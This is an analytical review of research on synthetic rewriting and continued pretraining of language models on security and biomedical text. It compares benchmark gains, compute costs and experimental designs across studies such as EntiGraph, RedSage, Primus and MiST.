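The method's name comes from *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024). The team started with 265 articles and short books, only 1.3 million tokens in all, from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test. After ordinary continued pretraining on this text, Llama 3 8B did worse on questions about the articles than before, even though the team had tuned the number of passes and the share of replay. They suggest that training on such a narrow set of text damaged the model's general English, and that a model learns little from a fact that appears in only one form.

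Their alternative, EntiGraph, uses GPT-4 to list the people, places and concepts in a document, then to write about how pairs and triples of them are related in that document. A document with 30 of these items has 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, so even a short document can produce a lot of text.

EntiGraph turned the 1.3 million tokens into 455 million. Training on this synthetic text raised the model's accuracy from 39.5% to 56.2% on 4,609 four-choice questions, answered without access to the articles. Giving the original model relevant passages with each question (retrieval) raised its accuracy to 60.4%, so the gain from training was 80% as large as the gain from retrieval. Each doubling of the synthetic text added roughly the same number of points. Accuracy rose more slowly with plain paraphrases, which the team stopped making at 38 million tokens.

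### Rewriting compared with repetition

*Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues at Meta, 2025) gives the clearest comparison with repetition. The team trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on a small set of Wikipedia articles, each copy on a different form of the text, then asked 3,449 obscure questions that the articles answer. Without this training, the model got 7.4% right. Repeating the articles raised this to 15.9%, paraphrases to 25.7%, and questions and answers to 47.9%. In the team's own method, Active Reading, the model proposes ways to study each document, such as making a timeline or linking a new fact to a familiar one, then writes text that applies them. Training on that text raised the score to 66.3% when the model was told what kind of test to expect, and 63.3% when it wasn't.

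In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) generated up to 700 million synthetic tokens from the QuALITY articles. Each method used alone levelled off below the accuracy of retrieval. An equal mix of questions and answers with rewritten documents reached 67.0%, and focusing each rewritten document on a particular question raised this to 68.2%.

| Experiment | Source | Synthetic text | Score after repetition | Score after rewriting | Score with documents at hand |
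|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, QuALITY | 1.3 million tokens | 455 million tokens | below 39.5% | 56.2% | 60.4% |
| Lin and colleagues, Wikipedia | about 0.1% of all articles | about 4 billion words | 15.9% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| Lin and colleagues, finance | company filings | about 4 billion words | 10.5% | 26.8% | 44.4% |
| Han and colleagues, QuALITY | about 1.6 million tokens | 700 million tokens | not tested | 68.2% | 65.3% |

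The two QuALITY rows are not directly comparable, because the teams used different versions of Llama and different retrieval software. In the finance row, many questions require working with figures as well as remembering them, and the trained model still scored far below one that was given the filing.

A few rewrites per document may not be enough. *SPA* (2026) reports 58.2% accuracy on questions about 200 short passages with five rewrites of each passage, and higher accuracy with 27.

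Han and colleagues also ran the experiment closest to hospital use, training a Llama model on 400 clinical documents averaging 12,000 tokens. The trained model scored 71.2% without retrieval, barely above the untrained model's 70.0% with retrieval. Adding retrieval to the trained model raised its score to 80.3%. A hospital that can search its own records would probably gain most from combining training and retrieval.

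### What a rewritten token is worth

All these sources are tiny beside the open literature. For larger ones, Qin and colleagues offer a way to price synthetic text, in the compute-data scaling laws they published in July 2026. They treat each repeated or paraphrased token as a fraction η of a fresh one:

effective text = D + η × D′

Here D is the source text and D′ is the text derived from it. If x is D′ ÷ D, the amount of derived text as a multiple of the source, then

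η = (r₁ ÷ x) × (1 − e^(−x/r₁))

This is the 2023 repetition formula, rewritten to give the average value per derived token. Paraphrase has its own r₁, which falls faster than repetition's r₁ as models grow and as source text per parameter rises.

Their fitted constants give the following average fractions for models with 20 source tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for efficient training:

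| Model size (parameters) | 3 extra passes | 3 paraphrases of everything | 15 extra passes | 15 paraphrases of everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| 100 million | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| 600 million | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.05 |

Paraphrasing works better than the alternative for the smallest model and much worse for the largest. If the formula is extended to an eight-billion-parameter model and the 76 billion tokens of open biomedical literature, any amount of paraphrasing would be equivalent to only 8% more text. But that is again an extrapolation far beyond the models in the study, and the paraphrases came from a weak model with 1.7 billion parameters.

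The formula conflicts less with the QuALITY results than it seems to, because it strongly favours paraphrase when text is scarce relative to the model's size, and Yang and colleagues had one source token for every 6,000 parameters. Qin and colleagues also used a different measure, prediction of general web text, which depends on much more than whether a model remembers the facts in a particular document.

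A stronger challenge to the formula comes from *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026). Yu and Xiong trained a 2-billion-parameter model from scratch on 4 billion tokens of web text, either repeating the text until it stopped helping or adding rewritten versions. Average accuracy on nine general tests was 54.5% with repetition and 58.6% with rewriting. They estimate that repetition was as good as 22 billion fresh tokens and rewriting as good as 74 billion. The formula from Qin and colleagues would put the ceilings at about 30 billion and 24 billion respectively, which is roughly right for repetition but far too low for this kind of rewriting.

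One likely reason is that Yu and Xiong trained their rewriting model to rewrite well and updated it as the main model learned, while Qin and colleagues used a fixed one. The choice of tests probably helped too. The rewritten text beat fresh web text on average (58.6% against 57.8%), but its advantage came from tests such as school science questions, which resemble the questions and answers in the synthetic text. Fresh text was better on HellaSwag, which asks for the best continuation of a passage, so I would treat 74 billion as an upper estimate of what the rewriting was worth.

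### RedSage's dialogues

In a small example from security, Suryanto and colleagues turned RedSage's 150 million tokens of curated seed text into 353 million tokens of dialogue. One model planned what each passage could teach, and another wrote conversations between a user and an assistant from that plan. The 28,637 documents produced 266,180 dialogues, about nine each. Articles on general security knowledge grew more than fivefold, while the command-line guides, which were already long, did not quite double.

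The team used the dialogues for fine-tuning after continued pretraining, so they served mainly to teach the model how to respond. The team also expanded the seed text very little. At EntiGraph's ratio of 350, it would have become 52 billion tokens, four times the estimated supply of open security text. An assessor should leave such a corpus out of any count of unique tokens, as with the text made from biology databases.

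### What rewriting can and cannot add

The Wikipedia result is surprising because the articles were not new to the model. As Lin and colleagues point out, every mainstream model has been trained on Wikipedia's facts several times, yet Llama could answer only 7.4% of the questions. Rewriting the articles made it possible for the model to use facts it had stored poorly or could not recall. Subtracting text that a base model has already been trained on is right when estimating new information, but it can therefore understate what a group could gain by rewriting that text.

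Part of the gain comes from practice at recalling. Han and colleagues trained a model on rewritten QuALITY stories mixed with questions and answers about the unrelated clinical documents. It did better on the stories than a model trained on the same kind of rewritten stories alone, so some of what it learned from the questions carried over to the stories. Questions about the stories themselves helped more, which suggests that they also taught facts.

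Rewriting can make explicit the conclusions that a source only implies. Suppose one chapter of a book mentions that Anna runs a bakery and another places the bakery in Lyon. A model trained on the book may learn both facts without connecting them, but a rewrite can include the conclusion that Anna works in Lyon. Rewriting cannot reveal Anna's age if the book neither states nor implies it.

Yang and colleagues turn this into a simple mathematical model in which facts are links between items. A rewrite can add a link between two items only if a chain of existing links joins them. Accuracy rises quickly, then more slowly, and levels off at the share of pairs that such chains connect. Their formula closely fits EntiGraph's results up to 455 million tokens, although it assumes that the writer makes no mistakes and adds nothing of its own.

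This limit matters more in science than in a reading test. A thousand rewrites of a clinical trial report may help a model remember the result, but they add no evidence beyond the original trial.

### Errors and sameness

Models that rewrite text differ widely in how often they make things up. When Yu and Xiong used an ordinary one-billion-parameter model to turn web pages into questions and answers, 57% of its outputs had wrong or unsupported answers. After they trained it to stay faithful to the page, 96% of its outputs passed an automatic judge. That figure may be too high, because the same judge supplied the reward during training and was wrong about 5% of the time.

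Text from the untrained writer still beat repetition on general tests, but the benefit was about half that of the trained writer's text. I doubt it would do as well in a specialist field. A made-up answer about a web page may do little harm to a model's grasp of English, but a medical text with a wrong dose teaches the model that dose. Yang and colleagues found no factual errors in a sample they checked of GPT-4's text about a few of the books, but they warn that rewriting a complex research paper could produce more errors.

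The other common problem is that the generated texts are too similar to each other. Lin and colleagues found that all the methods soon covered most of the answers, but that paraphrases and question sets repeated much more of their own wording than Active Reading did. Variety is therefore a likelier reason than coverage for Active Reading's better results. There are only so many ways to paraphrase a page, which would also explain why the gains from paraphrasing levelled off first.

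Models that rewrite text also tend to use predictable wording. In Yu and Xiong's tests, an ordinary model's paraphrases lost much of the unusual language found in real web text. Training the model reduced this loss but did not eliminate it.

### When a stronger model does the writing

If the model that writes the new text is stronger than the model being trained, it may add information that the source never contained, which the trained model can then learn. This is called distillation. It makes results harder to interpret, because a gain that seems to come from a small corpus may partly come from the stronger model.

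Distillation cannot explain all of EntiGraph's gain. GPT-4 scored 51.3% on the QuALITY questions without the articles, while a much smaller model trained on GPT-4's text scored 56.2%. In the Wikipedia experiment, Llama 8B learned slightly more from text it wrote itself (66.3%) than from text by the 70-billion-parameter version (62.3%). Han and colleagues found that using the larger model to write the text made almost no difference for questions and answers but clearly improved rewritten documents. Their sources were mostly obscure stories, so the improvement more plausibly came from the larger model's better writing than from its extra knowledge.

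Biomedicine is different because a strong general model already contains much of the field's knowledge. For RedSage, Suryanto and colleagues used models with 70 and 72 billion parameters to write and check test questions from the seed text. If the same models wrote the dialogues, which seems likely, the eight-billion-parameter RedSage may have gained some security knowledge from them as well as from the 150 million tokens of seed text. An assessor should therefore treat the model that writes the new text as a second source of information.

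### What rewriting costs

Writing a token takes only a forward pass, so it needs less compute per parameter than training does. For a writer with M parameters, a trained model with N parameters and D synthetic tokens, Han and colleagues estimate

compute ≈ 2 × M × D + 6 × N × D

If a model writes its own training text, the writing adds a third to the compute needed for training. If a 70-billion-parameter model writes the text to train an eight-billion-parameter model, the writing takes about three times as much compute as the training. Even so, the writing for their largest run would take about 90 H100-hours at 40% of peak speed. The real figure would be higher, because chips usually run less efficiently when generating text and this estimate leaves out the compute for reading the source text.

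The gains from rewriting a small set of articles have not fully carried over to much larger collections. When Lin and colleagues added more Wikipedia articles to the training set, the model's recall of the original ones fell substantially, and recovered only after they changed the training settings and mixed in much more general text. They eventually rewrote 6 million articles into 1 trillion tokens and trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 8 trillion tokens, including repeats and general text. Its score on a broad test of obscure facts rose from 7.3% to 23.5%, above the 17.1% of Llama 3.1 405B but far below the 66% reached on the small set of articles.

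The Open Access Subset of PubMed Central has a similar number of articles, about 6.4 million. Rewriting them to produce as many new tokens per article as for Wikipedia would yield about 1.1 trillion tokens, only 20 times the 53 billion in the originals. Writing this text with an eight-billion-parameter model and training the same model on it in the same way would take about 295,000 H100-hours, or $740,000 at $2.50 an hour. A company with $1 million that would otherwise run out of useful biomedical text could spend most of its budget this way to improve the model's recall of the original articles.

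## What continued pretraining has been measured to add

Continued pretraining on security or biomedical text has usually raised test scores by one to five percentage points, and corpus size has predicted the gain poorly. The base model has mattered more. In one set of security tests, an unmodified Qwen3-8B-Base beat a specialist model built on Llama 3.1 8B by four points. An unmodified Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters also beat specialist models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters in one set of medical tests.

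### RedSage

Suryanto and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B-Base before and after continued pretraining on nine existing sets of security questions, showing each model five worked examples first. Training on 11.7 billion tokens of web-filtered text, which took about 3,200 A100-hours, raised the average from 80.81% to 82.66%. Training on curated text alone raised it to 84.45%, about twice the gain from far less text. Training on the web text and then the curated text raised it to 84.56%. It is unclear whether the curated-only run used only the 0.15 billion tokens of seed text or also the extra dump of 0.7 billion.

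Most of the improvement came from two tests about published vulnerabilities. In root-cause mapping, the model reads a description of a vulnerability and must identify the category of software weakness that caused it. In the other test, KCV, it must judge whether statements about particular vulnerabilities are true.

| Training text | Root-cause mapping | KCV | Mean of the other seven tests | Mean of all nine |
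|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-8B-Base) | 63.50 | 75.05 | 84.11 | 80.81 |
| Web-filtered | 67.60 | 81.34 | 85.00 | 82.66 |
| Curated | 78.60 | 85.47 | 85.14 | 84.45 |
| Both | 78.40 | 87.20 | 85.06 | 84.56 |

On the other seven tests, all three versions gained about one point, and the curated text had almost no advantage over the web text.

The curated text closely resembles the two vulnerability tests. The seed text includes MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses, whose entries are the possible answers in root-cause mapping. The dump includes National Vulnerability Database records, which often name the weakness category, so some could contain the answer to a test question. Suryanto and colleagues removed fine-tuning dialogues that resembled questions in their own benchmark, but they describe no such check on the pretraining text. Better root-cause mapping is useful to analysts who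 sort vulnerabilities, but it is weak evidence of broader knowledge.

For its own benchmark, the team had language models write 30,000 multiple-choice questions from the seed text. Qwen3-8B-Base answered 84.24% correctly before the team trained it on that text, and 85.21% afterwards. Few tests would favour the training text more, yet accuracy rose by less than one percentage point. The base model must already have known most of the answers, and one pass through the text taught it few of the rest. This fits the Wikipedia experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which repeating the original articles taught a model much less than training it on rewritten versions did.

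The training lowered average accuracy on six general tests from 70.86% to 69.23%, although the web corpus included general text for replay.

The RedSage paper's headline gain of 5.59 points comes from a different comparison, between a version of RedSage fine-tuned on security and general dialogues (81.30%) and the released Qwen3-8B (75.71%), both tested without worked examples. The gain includes the effect of fine-tuning, so it overstates the effect of continued pretraining. The base model had already reached 80.81% when given worked examples.

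### Foundation-Sec-8B and Primus

In the same nine tests, Foundation-Sec-8B scored 76.90%, compared with 75.44% for Llama 3.1 8B, the model Cisco started from. Both scored well below Qwen3-8B-Base. The root-cause mapping score rose by 9.6 points, while the average of the other eight tests rose by 0.4.

Kassianik and colleagues found similar results in their own tests, averaged over ten trials. The score for root-cause mapping rose from 63.0% to 72.0%, and accuracy on questions about threat intelligence rose from 62.3% to 66.2%. The score on CyberMetric, a test of general security knowledge, stayed at 84.8%, and the score on SecBench, another broad test, fell from 73.5% to 72.3%. Standard deviations were about one point on most tests, so the fall on SecBench could easily be noise.

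For Primus, Yu and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which was already trained for dialogue. They trained it for two passes on their curated corpus, their web-filtered corpus, or both. The run on both took 960 Nvidia H200 GPU-hours.

Yu and colleagues report an improvement of 15.88%, which Mayoral-Vilches incorrectly repeats as 15.88 percentage points. The figure is the relative change in a total, calculated by adding the scores from six tests and subtracting the average error on a seventh, in which models predict how severe a vulnerability is. The total rose from 2.29 to 2.66, and nearly half of the increase came from the severity test. On the five tests scored by plain accuracy, the average rose from 65.9% to 68.7%, or 2.8 percentage points.

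How a team runs a test can affect the score more than the training does. On SecEval, a set of about 2,000 security questions, Yu and colleagues found that the combined run raised the score from 49.7% to 50.1%. Suryanto and colleagues tested the same two models on the same benchmark without worked examples and found a rise from 35.4% to 61.2%. The two gains are too different to both reflect what the model learned about security. Without examples to copy, the original model probably often gave its answers in the wrong format.

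### A controlled comparison in security

In *MiST*, Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (2026) ran a control that the other security studies lack. They gave two copies of Qwen3-8B-Base identical fine-tuning, but first trained one of them for two passes over a corpus of about 1.2 billion tokens of synthetic text written from curated security sources. That copy averaged 62.4% accuracy on 13 tests, compared with 57.6% for the other.

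The released Qwen3-8B scored 48.6% on these tests. Fine-tuning accounted for nearly two thirds of the 13.8-point improvement. Without the control, the team could have credited all of it to its security corpus. RedSage's final version scored 56.5%, slightly below the control model that had skipped the extra stage. However, Ovadia and colleagues chose the fine-tuning data and the tests, which may have favoured their own models.

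The team also removed vulnerability records that appeared in the root-cause test. The extra stage still added 7.1 points on that test, about half as much as RedSage gained, which suggests that leaked answers do not explain all of the earlier improvements. The team acknowledges that its filters could still have missed reworded test questions.

Another run used 2.4 billion tokens of ordinary security text, including Primus, instead of the synthetic corpus, with the same fine-tuning. The resulting model did worse on nearly all the tests, even though this corpus was twice as large.

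### Biomedical models

Touchent and colleagues started from a checkpoint of OLMo2 7B saved before the final stage of its pretraining. They trained copies of it on different versions of a PubMed Central corpus, using 33.6 billion tokens and about 8,700 chip-hours on AMD's MI250X for each copy. Training on the unmodified articles raised the average score on nine medical tests from 59.09% to 60.41%. For another version, the team removed paragraphs with little educational value, included articles with clinical or French content more than once, and labelled each paragraph by type. Training on that version raised the average to 61.08%, and matched the first result after about a third of the tokens.

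These differences depend on few questions. More than half of the 1.32-point gain from plain articles came from a test of college medicine, where the model answered 11 more of the 173 questions correctly. Accuracy fell by 0.48 points on MedQA, a much larger set of questions styled after the US medical licensing exam, and rose by 0.77 points on MedMCQA, a large set from Indian entrance exams.

The team also did not train a copy of the model on 33.6 billion tokens of general text for comparison. During training, they gradually lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model's weights, as OLMo's developers do in their final stage. This often improves a model whatever the text is about, so part of the gain may have nothing to do with biomedicine.

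Repeating articles with mainly clinical content ten times lowered the average to 58.70%, slightly below the starting point. The professional medicine score rose by 4.04 points, but the MedQA score fell by 3.38. Both tests use questions in the style of the licensing exam, so the gain on professional medicine does not establish that clinical text helps with clinical questions.

Older results are similar. According to Touchent and colleagues, continued pretraining improved Meditron-70B by 1.8 points and took about 42,500 A100-hours. BioMistral-7B, trained on 3 billion tokens in 640 A100-hours, lost 0.9 points. It scored 2.9 points above the original model only after its developers merged the two models' weights. In Touchent's tests, Meditron-70B averaged 64.49%, while Llama 3 8B, with no extra medical training, averaged 69.90%.

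*When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, 2026) is the newest controlled comparison and covers more base models. The team trained eight Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on German medical web pages. Each model made one pass over 9.5 billion tokens, and the team compared 18 checkpoints from that pass with the original model. Training Qwen2.5 7B took about 250 H100-hours. Before testing each checkpoint, the team merged it with the original model to preserve its ability to hold a conversation. Merging may also have weakened the effect of the training.

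Two of the eight models barely improved on multiple-choice questions. Among the other six, the median model made 90% of its total gain in the first 3.5 billion tokens and the last 10% in the remaining 6 billion. Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 0.6B gained the most in their families, while Qwen3-8B barely changed.

Doll and colleagues also had another language model judge written answers. The judge's preference for the trained models levelled off after about 1.7 billion tokens, and the early gains were mostly in style. A model's answers can therefore sound more like a doctor's before their medical content improves, so a short demonstration could easily mislead people about what the training added.

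### The results side by side

The table's compute figures are estimates that assume six operations per parameter per token. The Primus scores are averages of the five accuracy tests.

| Model and training text | Base model | Tokens trained on (billions) | Compute (10²⁰ operations) | Before (%) | After (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedSage, web-filtered | Qwen3-8B-Base | 11.7 | 5.6 | 80.81 | 82.66 | +1.85 |
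| RedSage, curated | Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.15 or 0.85 | 0.1 or 0.4 | 80.81 | 84.45 | +3.64 |
| RedSage, both | Qwen3-8B-Base | 12.5 | 6.0 | 80.81 | 84.56 | +3.75 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 2.4 | 75.44 | 76.90 | +1.46 |
| Primus, curated | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.4 | 0.2 | 65.9 | 66.9 | +1.0 |
| Primus, web-filtered | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 5.1 | 2.5 | 65.9 | 68.2 | +2.3 |
| Primus, both | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 5.5 | 2.6 | 65.9 | 68.7 | +2.8 |
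| MiST, synthetic | Qwen3-8B-Base | about 2.4 | 1.2 | 57.6 | 62.4 | +4.8 |
| Biomed-Enriched, plain | OLMo2 7B | 33.6 | 14 | 59.09 | 60.41 | +1.32 |
| Biomed-Enriched, selected | OLMo2 7B | 33.6 | 14 | 59.09 | 61.08 | +1.99 |
| German medicine | Qwen3-8B | 9.5 | 4.3 | – | – | almost none |
| Meditron-70B | Llama 2 70B | 46 | 190 | – | – | +1.8 |
| BioMistral-7B, unmerged | Mistral 7B | 3 | 1.3 | – | – | −0.9 |

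The tests differ between studies, so even the last column is only roughly comparable. Still, Meditron-70B used more than 150 times as much compute as MiST and gained less than half as much.

### Small curated corpora and large filtered ones

RedSage gained more from curated text, while Primus gained more from web text. One likely reason is that Primus made only two passes over 0.19 billion curated tokens, which gave the model less than a tenth as much training as two passes over the web corpus. The learning rate was also very low, at one millionth, so the curated run may hardly have changed the model.

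The Primus and RedSage texts also differed in content. More than half of Primus's curated tokens are short vulnerability entries, and training on them raised the root-cause mapping score by only 1.9 points. RedSage's seed text includes full pages from the weakness catalogue, which average over 1,200 tokens each and would be more useful for learning what each category means.

In both projects, the best average came from using both kinds of text. For RedSage, the web text added only 0.11 points over the curated text alone, though the web text was at least 13 times as large. For Primus, adding the curated corpus to the web corpus brought another 0.6 points with about 7% more training. Curated text is therefore a sensible starting point for a small group that doesn't expect the gains to extend far beyond the subjects the text covers.

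Mayoral-Vilches describes a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on a curated corpus of only 126 million words. It scored 71.8% on the threat-intelligence questions and 93.3% on CyberMetric. He gives no scores for the model before this training. In Cisco's tests, the unmodified Llama 3.1 70B scored 67.8% and 91.8%, so the small corpus may have added a few points, but the models and test conditions differed.

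### Why the gains might be small

Larger corpora did not bring larger gains across these studies, which suggests that a shortage of text does not explain why the gains were small. In the German experiment, the gains had mostly stopped less than halfway through a single pass, while the model was still training on new pages. The learning rate falls over a run, which always flattens the end of the curve, but at 3.5 billion tokens it was still about four fifths of its peak. More useful text could still be in short supply, since most of those pages may have repeated familiar facts in similar words.

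The idea that the base model already knows the field has better support. Qwen3-8B-Base could answer most of the questions written from RedSage's seed text before the RedSage team trained it. Qwen3-8B also gained less from training on German medical text than the older Qwen2.5 7B, and Alibaba had trained the Qwen3 models on about twice as much text as the Qwen2.5 models. But prior knowledge does not predict every result. Foundation-Sec-8B started from a weaker model than RedSage, yet gained less in the same tests.

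Some security tests are also close to their ceiling. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 92.70% on questions about software weaknesses and 93.81% on questions about attackers' methods. GPT-5, a much stronger model, scored 92.70% and 92.41%, although it was given no worked examples. Once a small model matches a large one, the remaining errors may come mostly from ambiguous questions or wrong answer keys, which further training can do little to fix. Even the best version of OLMo2 7B answered fewer than half of the MedQA questions correctly, so a ceiling cannot explain the biomedical results.

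Multiple-choice tests may also miss practical skill. MiST's evaluation left out log analysis, incident response, the use of software tools and long tasks. It included PrimeVul, which pairs flawed code with its corrected version and counts a pair only if the model judges both correctly. The extra training raised the score from 2.9% to 14.0%, the best in the comparison when models answered directly, but still below the 25% expected from random guessing. The test is so hard that a model could learn something useful without its score reflecting it.

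Continued pretraining may help more once a model is trained further. When Ovadia and colleagues fine-tuned MiST and Qwen models on PrimeVul's training examples, the MiST models improved considerably more. MiST also stayed ahead of Qwen3-8B throughout reinforcement learning on three vulnerability-classification tasks. A capable adversary would not stop at continued pretraining, so a risk assessment that tests only the base model could understate what the text contributed.

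The evidence from medicine is less encouraging. Doll and colleagues tested their models on 180 health conversations from HealthBench, which grades answers against criteria written by physicians. Only two of the eight models clearly improved on their starting scores, and these two also had the clearest multiple-choice gains. Continued pretraining therefore does not seem to have produced a large practical improvement that the multiple-choice tests missed, though most of the prompts were machine translations and the models had no further fine-tuning.

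The gain may depend more on the kind of training text than on the kind of test. Mayoral-Vilches cites Cyber-Zero, a project that trained a model on simulated records of people solving security contests. The model solved 13.1 percentage points more contest tasks than its baselines. That is several times the usual gain from articles and web pages, and it supports his argument that records of work are the scarce resource.

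Low learning rates could explain part of the pattern in security. RedSage's rate was a twentieth of MiST's, and Primus's was a fiftieth. A low rate protects general ability but limits how much a model learns from each token. However, the biomedical runs on OLMo2 used a slightly higher rate than MiST and still gained little.

*A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* cites a 2021 argument, from researchers who worked with much smaller models, that continued pretraining suffers mainly because the general model's vocabulary does not suit the field. The mismatch is probably less important now, since current tokenizers handle biology preprints at least as efficiently as encyclopaedia articles.

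### An experiment that would separate the limits

In most of these studies, a larger corpus also meant more training, so nobody can tell which of the two produced the gain. A better experiment would vary the number of unique tokens and the number of passes independently. With the roughly 13 billion tokens of open security text, a team could train nine copies of a model:

| Unique tokens (billions) | 1 pass | 4 passes | 16 passes |
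|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 3 | 12 |
| 3 | 3 | 12 | 48 |
| 12 | 12 | 48 | 192 |

Each cell gives the number of training tokens, in billions. Three of the nine copies would each train on 12 billion tokens and so use the same compute. If the one with the most unique text clearly did best, text would be the limit. If all three did equally well and further passes over the 12 billion tokens kept helping, compute would be the limit. If none of the nine copies improved much, the cause would more likely be the base model's existing knowledge, the training settings or the tests.

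The smaller corpora would have to be random samples of the largest, because otherwise the quality of the text would change along with the amount. Each copy would also need its own full training run, because an early checkpoint from a long run has not had the same learning-rate schedule as a finished short run.

The team would then repeat the grid on several base models, ideally including one with published training data (such as OLMo), one with very heavy pretraining (such as Qwen3), and one whose developer had left most of the field's text out of the training data. For each base model, the team would also train a copy on general text alone, to measure how much improvement comes from extra training of any kind.

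Every copy should get the same fine-tuning before the final tests, which should include both practical tasks and questions about documents newer than the base model. The tests also need to be large. At around 80% accuracy, it takes about 13,000 questions for a one-point difference between two models to reach twice its standard error, although comparing the models question by question would reduce that number.

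For an eight-billion-parameter model, the nine runs would take about 11,000 H100-hours. Using three base models and adding an equal amount of replay would bring the total to about 66,000 H100-hours, or $165,000 at $2.50 an hour. That is a lot for a university group, but only about a quarter of the computing time Qin and colleagues used for their scaling laws.

Each existing study covers part of this design. Doll and colleagues used eight base models and many checkpoints but made only one pass through the text, so new text and compute increased together. Touchent and colleagues kept compute fixed and repeated some articles ten times, but this also changed the mix of subjects. Ovadia and colleagues kept the fine-tuning fixed and changed the form of the text, but the amount changed too.

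Yu and colleagues ran the closest test of unique text at equal compute, though it was small. They removed duplicates from their strictly filtered web text, which cut it from 1.21 billion tokens to 0.23 billion, and drew another 0.23 billion tokens at random from the original set, with its duplicates. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for two passes on each, and the version trained without duplicates did significantly better on multiple-choice questions. More distinct text therefore helped at equal compute. But random sampling also favours pages that many sites copy, which may be worse to learn from, and each corpus was less than a fiftieth of the estimated supply of open security text.
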